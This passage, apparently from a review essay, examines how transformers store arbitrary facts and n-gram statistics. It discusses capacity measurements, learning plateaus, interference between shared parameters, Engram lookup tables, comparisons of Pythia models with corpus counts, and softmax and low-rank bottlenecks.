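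Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text, where sharing information between examples does help. The models memorised their training sequences for as long as they had room. Loss on new text began to fall only once the training set held more information than the model could store. They tentatively suggest that a full model has to share information to save space. If so, a transformer may come to rely on shared features partly because it lacks room, and not only because it is biased towards them. But these results come from very long training on small datasets, and they don't show which kind of solution a transformer learns first.

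### Facts and the number of exposures

Reproducing a string token by token is different from knowing a fact that can appear in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had earlier measured the storage of such facts using invented people. Each person has a name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. The employer determines the working city, but the other attributes are random, so they can't be predicted from other people's attributes. Sentence templates turn each person's attributes into short biographies, with a new selection and order of sentences each time.

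A person's attributes, together with a randomly chosen pronoun, contain 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate how much a model has learned about N people from its remaining losses, here in bits:

bits stored = N × (log₂ N₀ − loss on a name) + N × (47.6 − loss on the attributes)

N₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million. A model that has learned everything has no loss on the attributes but still has a loss of log₂ N on the name, because it can't predict whose biography comes next.

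After 1,000 exposures to each person, transformers with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of 2 to 2.3 bits per parameter. They learned the facts almost perfectly when the facts needed no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can learn the facts about roughly 30,000 people. After 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

The architecture also mattered less after more exposures. After 1,000 exposures, even transformers without feedforward layers reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 exposures, removing the feedforward layers lowered capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. The LLaMA and Mistral designs, which use a different kind of feedforward layer, had 1.3 times lower capacity than GPT-2 after 100 exposures but matched it after 1,000. A later part of the same series, *Physics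 of Language Models* (2025), also notes that training beyond 100 exposures makes the differences between architectures smaller. In these experiments, architecture affected how fast transformers stored facts more than how many they could eventually store.

Other training data can slow storage much more. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. After 1,000 exposures, it was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than after 100 exposures without junk. Putting a special token before every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures to a factor of 2.

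### A plateau before the facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used similar biographies to follow learning over time. They trained transformers with 44 million parameters and tested them on sentences about people from the training data, in wordings the models had not seen for those people.

The loss on the attributes fell in two stages. The transformers first learned which universities, cities and so on occur. This brought the loss down to the lowest level possible using only the overall frequencies, without information about any individual. The loss then stayed at this level for a long time before the transformers began to learn who had studied where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

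This is partly because attention must first learn to find the right information. To recall a birth city, a transformer has to combine the parts of the name, look up the person and pass the result to the position just before the city. Until attention does this, the error in predicting the city barely reaches the vectors for the name. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by saving attention weights from different points in one training run and imposing them on a new transformer throughout its training. The new transformer had no plateau when the weights came from after the first run's plateau. It learned more slowly with weights from very early in training than with untrained weights, probably because the early weights focused on the kind of attribute and neglected the name.

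A recurrent network went through the same stages, so they are not specific to attention. Zucchet and colleagues also mention a statistical explanation for the plateau, which is that a learner must see several biographies of a person before it can tell that the attributes belong to that person. The near-proportional growth of the plateau supports this. But transplanting attention weights removed the plateau without adding any biographies, so the need for repeated evidence can't be the whole cause.

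When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter and the transformers learned to retrieve facts sooner, but they then learned the rare people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave both a shorter plateau and faster learning afterward. Some histories in a random n-gram table are also more common than others, so the average number of occurrences doesn't fully determine how long such a plateau would last.

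### Why shared parameters learn arbitrary facts slowly

A single gradient step shows why arbitrary facts take so many exposures. Suppose a network computes its logits as E h, and a training example has the feature vector h. With step size η, the example changes the logit of symbol y after another history, with features h′, by

η × (o_y − p_y) × (h · h′)

Here o_y is 1 if y was the observed symbol and 0 otherwise, p_y is the probability the network gave to y, and h · h′ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In a table, h · h′ is zero for any two different histories, so an example changes only one row. With shared features, an example changes every output parameter whose feature is active, and so changes the predictions after nearly every other history.

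Suppose there are 32,768 histories, as in the 8-symbol table with n = 6, and each has 128 random features equal to +1 or −1. All eight next symbols start with probability 1/8, and each history occurs once. A history's own example raises the logit of its observed symbol by η × 7/8 × 128 = 112η. The other 32,767 examples also change that logit. If their next symbols are unrelated, these changes have random signs and typically sum to about 680η in size. This interference is about six times as large as the useful change.

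If the next symbol does depend on the features, the same overlap helps. Suppose y is more likely whenever the first feature is +1. All 32,768 examples then provide evidence about the same entry of E, whereas each row of the table gets evidence from only one.

The calculation holds the features fixed, and with only 128 of them, no choice of E could fit the whole table. A real network can also change its lower layers until histories with different predictions have different enough vectors. The capacity measurements show that training can do this for very many arbitrary associations. But each correction disturbs others, so the associations have to appear many times in training.

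Zucchet and colleagues observed a related kind of interference when they continued training transformers on new people. Within a few hundred updates, the models lost much of their stored information about the original people while learning very little about the new ones. Their attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feedforward network without attention showed the same behaviour on a toy version of the task. This suggests that the damage occurs mainly in the feedforward layers. Mixing in biographies of the original people limited the eventual loss of information but did not prevent the initial drop. A table with a row for each person would not have this problem, because adding a row leaves the existing ones unchanged.

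### Does the 8-symbol table fit?

To compare the n-gram table with these capacities, we need to choose a precision for its probabilities. Suppose each row uses 3 bits to identify the most likely of the eight symbols and 4 bits for each of the other seven logits, measured as distances below the top logit in steps of 0.5. That makes 31 bits per row and about 1.0 million bits for the 32,768 rows. By a rough calculation, this rounding adds less than 1 bit to the divergence over a string of forty symbols. Storing each of the table's 229,000 free numbers in 8 bits would take 1.8 million bits.

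The capacities of Svete and colleagues' smallest and largest transformers, in millions of bits, would be as follows:

| Source of the estimate | Bits per parameter | 500,000 parameters | 4 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.5 | 1.75 | 14 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
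| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.78 | 0.39 | 3.1 |

The smallest transformers may not have had enough room for the 8-symbol table, but the largest did by every estimate, even with 8 bits per number. With the coarser rounding, the 12-symbol and 16-symbol tables would take about 12 million and 67 million bits. The 12-symbol table would fit only in the largest transformers, and only by the highest estimate, while the 16-symbol table wouldn't fit in any. A lack of capacity could therefore have contributed to the failures on those two tables, but it doesn't explain the failure on the 8-symbol one.

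A simple lack of exposures doesn't explain it either. Over ten passes, the transformers saw each history of the 8-symbol table about 610 times on average, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models already stored 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures. But one occurrence of a history reveals less about its row than one biography reveals about a person's birth city. Every biography of a person gives the same city, while the same history can lead to different symbols. The passes after the first also repeated the same occurrences, so they added no new evidence about the probabilities.

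Training was also short, at most about 3,900 updates, compared with 8,000 or 16,000 in several of Zucchet and colleagues' experiments and a million in Morris and colleagues'. It may therefore have stopped on a plateau like the one Zucchet and colleagues found.

### Adding a table to a language model

If networks store arbitrary associations slowly, an obvious remedy is to give them a table. The oldest way is to leave the network as it is and average its probabilities with those of a count-based model, as Bengio and colleagues did in 2003:

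p(y | history) = λ × p_count(y | history) + (1 − λ) × p_network(y | history)

With λ = 0.5, a word that has always followed this history in the corpus but gets only 0.2 from the network is assigned a probability of 0.6. *Infini-gram* (2024) extended the idea to counts from a trillion tokens, with no fixed n. Its model finds the longest ending of the history that occurs in the corpus and uses the frequencies of what followed it. Combining this model with existing neural language models improved their predictions. But the counts require access to the whole corpus, so this is not a comparison between models of equal size.

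A newer approach puts the table inside the network and trains both together. Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed a module of this kind, called Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Its rows contain learned vectors instead of next-symbol probabilities. At each position, it works as follows:

1. It replaces each token with a simplified version, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same. This reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
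2. It takes the last two and the last three tokens, for example "the Great" and "Alexander the Great".
3. A table with a row for every possible combination would be far too large. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns any input into a row number, therefore assigns each combination to a row in a table of manageable size. Different combinations sometimes land on the same row, so Engram uses eight tables with different hash functions for each length. Two phrases that collide in one table will rarely collide in all eight.
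4. It joins the 16 retrieved vectors into one vector e, which depends only on the last three tokens.
5. A gate compares e with the transformer's current vector h, which also contains information from the earlier text. If the two don't fit together, the gate moves towards 0.
6. Engram adds the gated result to h, after a small convolution that also takes in the results at a few earlier positions.

The gate is

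α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d )

The matrix W_K is learned, RMSNorm scales a vector to a standard size, d is the length of h, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The module then multiplies a second learned transformation of e by α. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the gate α is largest at the end of names and set phrases such as "the Milky Way" and "By the way".

Apart from collisions, each short history selects its own stored numbers, as the one-hot vector does in Svete and Cotterell's construction. A training example therefore updates only the rows it retrieves, and common phrases don't overwrite rare ones in the table. Because the lookup itself isn't learned, the transformer only has to learn how to use the retrieved vectors.

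### Comparisons at equal size

Adding a table could help simply by making the model larger, so Cheng and colleagues compared models with the same total number of parameters and the same computation per token. Their baseline is a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer with many feedforward networks, or experts, in each layer, only a few of which process any given token. Most of its parameters, like most rows of a table, are unused for each token.

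The baseline had 26.7 billion parameters and used 3.8 billion of them per token. For the Engram version, Cheng and colleagues reduced the number of selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 and put the freed 5.7 billion parameters into tables, which feed into layers 2 and 15 of 30. They trained both models on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

| Test | Experts only | Experts and tables |
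|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| BBH, mostly reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| CCPM, matching lines of Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 |

The version with tables did better on every test in the full comparison, though its loss was less than 1% lower. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied how the idle parameters were divided between experts and tables. The loss was lowest with about 75–80% in experts. With only 40% in experts, the loss was about the same as with experts alone, and giving nearly everything to the tables made it worse.

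*Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) also concludes that such modules are useful, but its evidence is weaker. Its module adds 0.8 billion parameters, and the main test is to switch the module off in a trained model. A model that has learned to rely on a component will get worse without it, even if the model could have learned to work without that component from the start.

The same objection applies to one of Cheng and colleagues' tests. With its tables switched off, their Engram model kept only 29% of its score on TriviaQA but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, so it had come to depend on the tables for facts. But the baseline without tables scored nearly as well on TriviaQA as the intact Engram model, so the experts can store most of these facts too.

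### What the tables improve

Engram raised scores by 5.0 points on BBH, but by only 1.9 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual knowledge. This suggests that it doesn't mainly make up for an inability to store arbitrary facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains to the computation that the tables save. An ordinary transformer uses several early layers to work out that the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refer to one person. A table can supply much of this information in one step, which leaves more layers for everything else.

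Measurements inside the models support this. When Cheng and colleagues applied the output matrix to the vectors after each layer, the Engram models' early layers came closer to the final prediction than the baseline's early layers did. By a standard measure of similarity, the vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model were most like those after about layer 12 of the baseline. In a smaller model with one module, the table helped most at layer 2 and less in later layers, where the transformer has presumably done much of this work already.

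One counterexample fits the same explanation. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language models, describes an Engram-style memory that the trained models hardly used. Its contribution was always below 0.85% of the size of the vector it was added to, and the developers removed it before release with almost no loss in performance. They suggest that the first two layers already did what the memory was meant to do, because they contain small convolutions that combine each token with the three before it. The developers did not isolate this cause, so it is only plausible.

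The equal-size comparison rules out extra parameters as the reason Engram does better. However, the 17 experts removed from each layer may have been contributing little, in which case almost any other use of their parameters might have helped. The best control would be a table of the same size that selects its rows in another way, for example by single tokens or by the transformer's current vector, but the comparison doesn't include one. In a separate experiment, Engram gained more from larger tables than OverEncoding, an earlier design that adds n-gram vectors to the input. This suggests that placement and gating matter. Since both designs use n-grams, the experiment can't isolate the benefit of n-grams themselves.

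Researchers also disagree about whether input tables help. Cheng and colleagues write that OverEncoding has not meaningfully improved mixture-of-experts models, even with extra parameters. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026) builds on the same design but reaches the more favourable conclusion stated in its title.

Such tables are attractive whatever the reason for their benefit, because they barely slow the model down. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the first layers are still running. Cheng and colleagues added a table with 100 billion parameters this way, and it slowed text generation by less than 3%. It is still unclear whether any leading released model uses one. DeepSeek released V4 three months after the Engram paper, and NVIDIA describes V4-Pro as a mixture-of-experts model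 with hybrid attention, which could be true with or without a lookup table.

The gains are better evidence that transformers use up layers recognising common phrases than that they can't store arbitrary facts. Engram's phrases are also far from a random table, since most combinations of tokens never occur and related phrases often have related continuations. A direct test would add a lookup keyed by the last five symbols to Svete and colleagues' transformers, keeping the total number of parameters the same. If the 8-symbol table was hard because histories interfered with each other, the new transformers should learn it in far fewer updates. If they still fail, something else in the training must be making the table hard to learn.

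## Pretrained models compared with the counts in their own corpora

The true probabilities of real text are unknown, but anyone with a model's training text can count how often each token followed a given context. Svete and colleagues found that transformers did worse than counting on large random tables. Comparing models with the counts from their training text is a rough check of whether the same holds for real text.

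### Why an unrestricted learner would copy the counts

The empirical next-token distribution of a context gives each token a probability equal to the fraction of the context's occurrences in the corpus that are followed by that token. If a context occurs four times, followed by "blue" three times and "clear" once, then "blue" has probability 3/4 and "clear" has 1/4. The counts are not smoothed, and the context can be any length.

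Suppose a context occurs N times, its empirical distribution is p, and the model predicts q. The context then adds this much to the training loss:

−N Σ p(y) log q(y) = N × [H(p) + KL(p, q)]

The entropy H(p) doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only if q equals p. In the example, predicting 3/4 and 1/4 gives a total loss of 2.25 nats over the four occurrences, while predicting 1/2 and 1/2 gives 2.77. A learner that could set its prediction for each context separately would therefore minimise the training loss by copying the counts.

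A transformer may not reproduce the counts in its training corpus, because it uses shared parameters to predict what follows different contexts and its training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Unsmoothed counts would also predict new text poorly.

### Matching predictions to n-gram rules

Most long contexts in new text never occurred in training, so they have no counts. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) therefore uses counts for parts of the last seven tokens. After "the tired dog", one rule uses counts of what followed all three words in the training data. Another drops "tired" and uses counts of what followed "the dog", and a third allows any word in place of "tired". For each of a transformer's predictions, Nguyen picked the rule with the closest distribution and checked whether the rule and the transformer had the same most likely token.

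The transformer had 160 million parameters and trained on 480 million tokens of synthetic children's stories. The table shows how often its predictions on new stories agreed with those based on counts from the training stories.

| Rules | Number of rules | Up to 3 tokens of context | Up to 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| longest ending found in the corpus | 1 | 48.7% | 56.7% |
| best exact ending | 8 | 52.2% | 65.6% |
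| best rule, tokens may be dropped | 128 | 53.1% | 71.1% |
| best rule, tokens may be dropped or replaced | 378 | 54.3% | 78.0% |

The numbers of rules are for seven tokens. A slightly different distance measure raised the highest figure to 79%. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia reached 68%.

These figures overstate how well n-gram counts predict a transformer's predictions. Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, and the best of 378 rules will sometimes match by luck. The first row uses a single fixed rule, which agrees with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. Nguyen presents the rules as descriptions rather than explanations because the method provides no way to know in advance which rule will fit.

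The rules are more useful for tracking how the transformer's predictions change during training. The predictions first moved closer to rules with short contexts. Later they moved away from rules that use up to four tokens of context but kept approaching those that use six or seven. Transformers trained on random hierarchies and in-context Markov chains also used short contexts before longer ones.

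### Exact contexts in the Pythia models

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, used larger models and only contexts that occur in the training data. The models were from Pythia, a family of transformers with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. Each model made about 300 billion predictions in training.

Most training contexts of more than about 20 tokens occur only once, so a random sample would be of little use. Izzo instead grouped contexts by length (1 to 64 tokens) and number of occurrences, and sampled from every group. This gave about 84,000 contexts, with a much larger share of frequent ones than a random sample would contain. Izzo measured the distance between the model and the counts with the same metric as Akyürek and colleagues, which ranges from 0 to 1.

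For 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056, so the model matched the counts almost exactly. That isn't 20% of the predictions a model makes on ordinary text, because the sample is so unusual. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but many contexts stayed close to the maximum distance. These are the medians for the model with 2.8 billion parameters:

| | Closest tenth | Whole sample | Farthest tenth |
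|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Occurrences in the corpus | 22,380 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy of the counts, nats | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction, nats | 0.001 | 2.64 | 4.61 |

The closest tenth of contexts consists largely of templates and code with practically one possible continuation. One example, a piece of the markup for references to supplementary material, occurs 6.4 million times. At least half of the farthest tenth occur no more than twice. On those contexts, the model usually spreads its probability over many tokens instead of confidently predicting a wrong one.

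Predictions for some frequent contexts were also far from the counts, and these contexts tended to have many possible continuations. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the rank correlation between the entropy of the counts and the prediction's distance from them was 0.81 for the largest model. For example, "private String" after a certain Java annotation occurs 14,151 times and is followed by a variable name. The counts have an entropy of 5.74 nats, about the same as an even choice among 300 names. The model's prediction had an entropy of 6.91 nats, and its distance from the counts was 0.79. If 300 names were equally likely, chance variation in 14,151 observations would typically produce a distance of about 0.06.

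### Predicting without the earlier text

Izzo concludes that models have difficulty representing genuine uncertainty, even with many examples. But training rarely requires the predictions Izzo tested. Izzo gave the model each context on its own, while only about seven of the 14,151 occurrences of "private String" would fall at the start of a 2,048-token training window. In the others, the model could use the preceding code to narrow down the name. A model can therefore predict well within each file without learning the average over all files, which is what the counts measure.

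Position by itself made almost no difference. Izzo also computed counts using only contexts at the start of a window, which are exactly what training targets when a context has nothing before it. The models were closer to the counts from all positions, which use about 2,049 times as many observations. Shifting the starting points by one token or by 1,024 hardly changed the distances. The models therefore also apply what they learn in the middle of a window at its start, but this doesn't replace the missing earlier text.

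Among frequent, high-entropy contexts, predictions were closer to the corpus counts when the context was longer, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance from the counts. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets a transformer express more distributions. The missing preceding text could explain this equally well, because a longer context leaves less of it out. One could test this by giving the model many real occurrences of a context with their preceding text and averaging its predictions. If the average matched the counts, the model would have learned the distribution and would only have trouble recovering it from a short excerpt.

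Both correlations come from the 12-billion-parameter model. That model and the 6.9-billion-parameter one started training with incorrectly set initial parameters, so they may perform worse than they should for their size. The pattern in the medians is nearly the same for models with 410 million, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters, so the incorrect initial parameters can't explain that pattern. The models in this family date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Nobody has repeated the measurements on leading models, whose training text is usually secret.

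### Systematic differences and chance

Random starting values and the order of the data also affect a model's predictions. To estimate their effect, Izzo used additional Pythia runs with the same architectures and corpus but different random choices. The average distance between runs was larger than the average distance from the counts for the models with 70 million parameters, but smaller for the two larger sizes in the comparison.

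A simple calculation helps to interpret this. Let the prediction of each run be a common average plus independent random variation with mean squared size σ², and let b be the distance from the common average to the counts. Then:

mean squared distance between two runs = 2σ²

mean squared distance from a run to the counts = σ² + b²

If chance were the only cause, b would be zero and the runs would be about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the counts. If the runs are closer to each other than to the counts, b² exceeds σ², so more than half of the squared distance from the counts is systematic. Izzo's distance is not a squared distance, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that the larger models deviate from the counts mainly in the same way in each run.

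Nguyen found a related pattern in five training runs that differed only in the order of the data. Where the runs agreed, some n-gram rule usually described their predictions well, even if the full context was rare. In those cases, the shared predictions often came from counts of a shorter context.

### When differing from the counts is better

A systematic difference can come from poor estimates in the counts rather than an error in the model, because every run is compared with the same counts. One of Izzo's sampled contexts, "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", occurs once in the corpus, so its empirical distribution puts all the probability on the word that came next. The model spread its probability widely, so its distance from the counts was close to 1. It would still do much better than the counts on a new occurrence, which will probably continue differently.

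Other rare contexts, such as error logs and numbered lists, also have only one observed continuation, but the model gave it a moderate probability. Izzo attributes the moderate probability to similar text elsewhere, since the exact contexts are too rare to memorise. Learning from similar contexts can therefore move a prediction towards or away from the counts, and either can be an improvement.

A model can also get worse at predicting new text as it gets closer to the counts. Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the children's stories ten times, until its loss on new stories rose. When Nguyen gave the model only two to seven tokens of context, its loss eventually rose on the training stories too. The model was memorising full contexts and getting worse at predicting from parts of them, which it needs to do for new text.

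Large deviations on frequent contexts are more likely to be errors, though missing earlier text may also explain them. For cases in between, the distance from the counts doesn't show whether a deviation is an error or useful generalisation. A better test would be to train a model on half of a corpus, compute smoothed counts from the same half, and compare their log-losses on the same contexts in the other half. The model's deviation would be useful generalisation if the model had the lower loss, and an error if the counts did.

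### Whether the output layer is too narrow

The output layer could cause some of the real errors. The rank of the logit matrix can't exceed the length of h, which is 2,560 in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*.

"Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck" hypothesised that natural language has a very high rank. The word "Korea" is likely after "north" in international news but unlikely in a textbook on US history. The paper considered such distinctions too varied to be combinations of a few hundred basic meanings. It proposed averaging the probabilities from several softmaxes, which removes the limit on rank. On a standard corpus, this lowered the perplexity of an LSTM from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement is only indirect evidence about the rank of English.

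Izzo tested the limit on the sampled contexts by giving each context and each token its own vector of 2,560 trainable numbers. The logits were the dot products of the context and token vectors, as in a transformer's output layer, but no network computed the context vectors from text. After training on the empirical distributions, this approximation fit them far more closely than even the largest Pythia models did. A rank of 2,560 therefore doesn't prevent a close fit to this sample.

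That is weaker evidence against high rank than it may seem. Even two numbers per vector are enough for contexts with a single continuation. If the token vectors are different points on a circle and h points towards one of them, that token has the highest logit, and making h longer brings the token's probability as close to 1 as we like. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves more generally that with two numbers, a model can give the most likely token in any context its correct probability to any precision. Half of Izzo's contexts have an entropy of less than about 0.24 nats, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 94% and 6%, so fitting them takes little rank.

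The sample is also small compared with the 300 billion predictions in training, although its contexts occur about 254 billion times in the corpus. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would hold for many more contexts. The free vectors alone contain about 215 million numbers and can't predict anything after a new context, so they are closer to a compressed table than to a language model.

### Whether too little of the gradient gets through

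A distribution that the output layer can represent can still be hard to learn, because the layer also compresses the training signal. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, the layers below receive only Eᵀg, so any part of g perpendicular to all the columns of E is lost. *Lost in Backpropagation* reports that this part makes up 95–99% of the gradient in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models.

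In the paper's main experiment, eight models with about 2 billion parameters had the same design except for the rank of the output matrix, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion. In a separate test on strings that repeat a single symbol, a transformer with an h of 576 numbers had more trouble learning the strings as the alphabet grew to 131,072 symbols, even though two numbers are enough to represent the language.

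The missing part of g matters less than its size suggests. If h changes by a small vector δ, the logits change by Eδ and the loss changes by about g · Eδ, which equals (Eᵀg) · δ. The layers below therefore receive the exact gradient for h. The missing part describes changes to the logits that no change in h could produce while E stays fixed. The gradient for E still uses all of g.

Lowering the rank of the output matrix also restricts the distributions that a model can express. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects by leaving the predictions and the updates to E unchanged and reducing only the rank of the gradient sent to the layers below. In a model with 2.26 million parameters, halving that rank raised the loss by 0.059 on average over five runs. Halving the rank of the output matrix itself raised the loss by 0.180, so by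 this comparison the weaker gradient accounts for about a third of the increase. In a smaller model, removing the supposedly lost part of the gradient from the updates to E raised the loss by 0.63, so ordinary training relies heavily on that part.

Murugan also questions the test with repeated symbols. With strings of 64 symbols, 41 million training tokens contain only about five separate strings for each of 131,072 symbols. In a simplified model that had to learn a fixed pairing of symbols, 128 occurrences of each symbol gave 100% accuracy when they came from separate strings, but 26.6% when they came from only two. The larger alphabets came with less independent data, but this result doesn't prove that a lack of strings caused the transformer's failure, because both the task and the model were different.

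A single author ran these experiments on very small models with the help of an AI system. The experiments remove directions that normally get through, so they can't show whether letting more through would help. Murugan tried several extra routes for the missing part, and none reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. *Lost in Backpropagation* reports that preliminary attempts at a remedy slowed learning.

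Izzo's approximation gives more direct evidence on whether this bottleneck explains the Pythia models' deviations. *Lost in Backpropagation* assumes that each context can take any vector h. Izzo's free vectors meet this assumption, and they fit the sampled distributions closely even though their training signal is also compressed to rank 2,560. The compression may slow learning, but it does not prevent it, at least for 84,000 contexts.

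The more likely obstacle is that a transformer has to compute h with parameters that all contexts share, so a correction for one context disturbs others, as in the earlier calculation for arbitrary facts. Training a Pythia-sized transformer on the 84,000 sampled distributions alone would be one way to check. If it matched them as well as the free vectors do, the likely reason the original models don't would be that they also have to fit the rest of the corpus.

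### Low rank across prompts and continuations

The softmax bottleneck concerns a single next token, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for shared structure in longer continuations. They combined up to 10,000 prompts with up to 10,000 continuations and recorded the model's logits for the token after each combination. For each continuation, they kept only the logits of the 50 tokens most likely to follow it without a prompt. Each row of the resulting matrix contains one prompt's logits after every continuation.

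If this matrix has low rank, a few numbers about a prompt determine how it affects the predictions after every continuation. The output layer limits the rank for each continuation separately, but this doesn't guarantee that the whole matrix has low rank, because the predictions after different continuations could depend on different features of the prompt.

Golowich and colleagues measured how much each successive direction contributes to the matrix. The i-th contribution fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most of the models they tested. When α is above 1/2, the squared contributions have a finite sum, so a fixed rank can reach a given relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas the necessary rank grows with the matrix if α is below 1/2.

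The necessary rank can still be very large. For OLMo-7b, α was 0.536, so the remaining squared error falls only as rank^(−0.072). If the pattern continues, halving that error requires a rank about 15,000 times as large.

Training creates this structure. In OLMo-1b before training, α was about 0.37. The error of low-rank approximations dropped sharply early in training and then rose slowly. Mamba, which isn't a transformer, shows the structure too. The matrices contain the models' logits rather than counts, because most combinations of a prompt and an unrelated continuation never occur in any corpus. So they don't directly measure how much of the structure is in the text. But different models had similar linear relationships between prompts, which suggests that much of the structure comes from the text rather than from one architecture.

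### Generating from a prompt through other prompts

These linear relationships make an unusual way of generating text possible. Golowich and colleagues first ran the target prompt and a set of other prompts with many test continuations. By regression, they found weights v_i such that the target's logits were approximately the weighted sum of the other prompts' logits. Generation then used only the other prompts:

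next-token probabilities = softmax(Σ v_i × logits after prompt i and the tokens generated so far)

At each step, they drew a token from these probabilities, added it to the end of every other prompt and repeated the calculation.

One experiment used OLMo-1b and 50 target prompts from Wikipedia, with five 15-token continuations generated for each prompt. The method's probabilities were closer to those of the model with the real prompt than those from an earlier training checkpoint or from the same model with a shortened context. Weights fitted only to the first token of the continuations worked well for that token but much worse for later ones, so the relationships across longer continuations mattered. The method still beat these alternatives when the other prompts and the test continuations were shuffled, meaningless tokens, though it was generally less accurate.

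The procedure still uses the target prompt, because finding the weights requires running that prompt with the test continuations. Golowich and colleagues suggest that a different model could supply the weights, but leave this for later work. They also note that later tokens are easier to predict because much of the information is in the recent tokens, which every prompt now shares.

### What low rank makes learnable

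Golowich and colleagues prove that a language has an exact rank of at most d in this sense if and only if a certain simple recurrent network can generate it. The network's state is d numbers. For each new token, the network multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, then uses an output matrix and softmax to turn the state into next-token probabilities. The language has shared features in a strong sense, because the same d numbers determine the predictions after every possible continuation.

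A distribution that needs only a small state can still be hard to learn from text. Suppose each string consists of random bits followed by the parity of an unknown subset of those bits, and the parity bit is sometimes wrong. A state of two numbers is enough to compute the probabilities: one number changes sign whenever a bit in the subset is 1, and the other stays constant. But computer scientists widely believe that no efficient method can find the subset from samples alone.

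*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) avoids this obstacle by letting the learner query the logits after any text it chooses. The paper proves that an algorithm can then learn a close approximation of any model with approximately low logit rank, in time polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. This method suits copying an existing model through its public interface, but a transformer in pretraining is trained only on samples.

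The theorem also requires the error to fall much faster with rank d than it does in practice, as about 1/d^C for some large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes roughly a thousand times the rank. Golowich and colleagues nevertheless ran a simplified version of the algorithm on an 8-million-parameter model of children's stories. The copy had rank 4,000 and produced readable but odd sentences, including one in which a baby bear "soundly looked down the newspaper".
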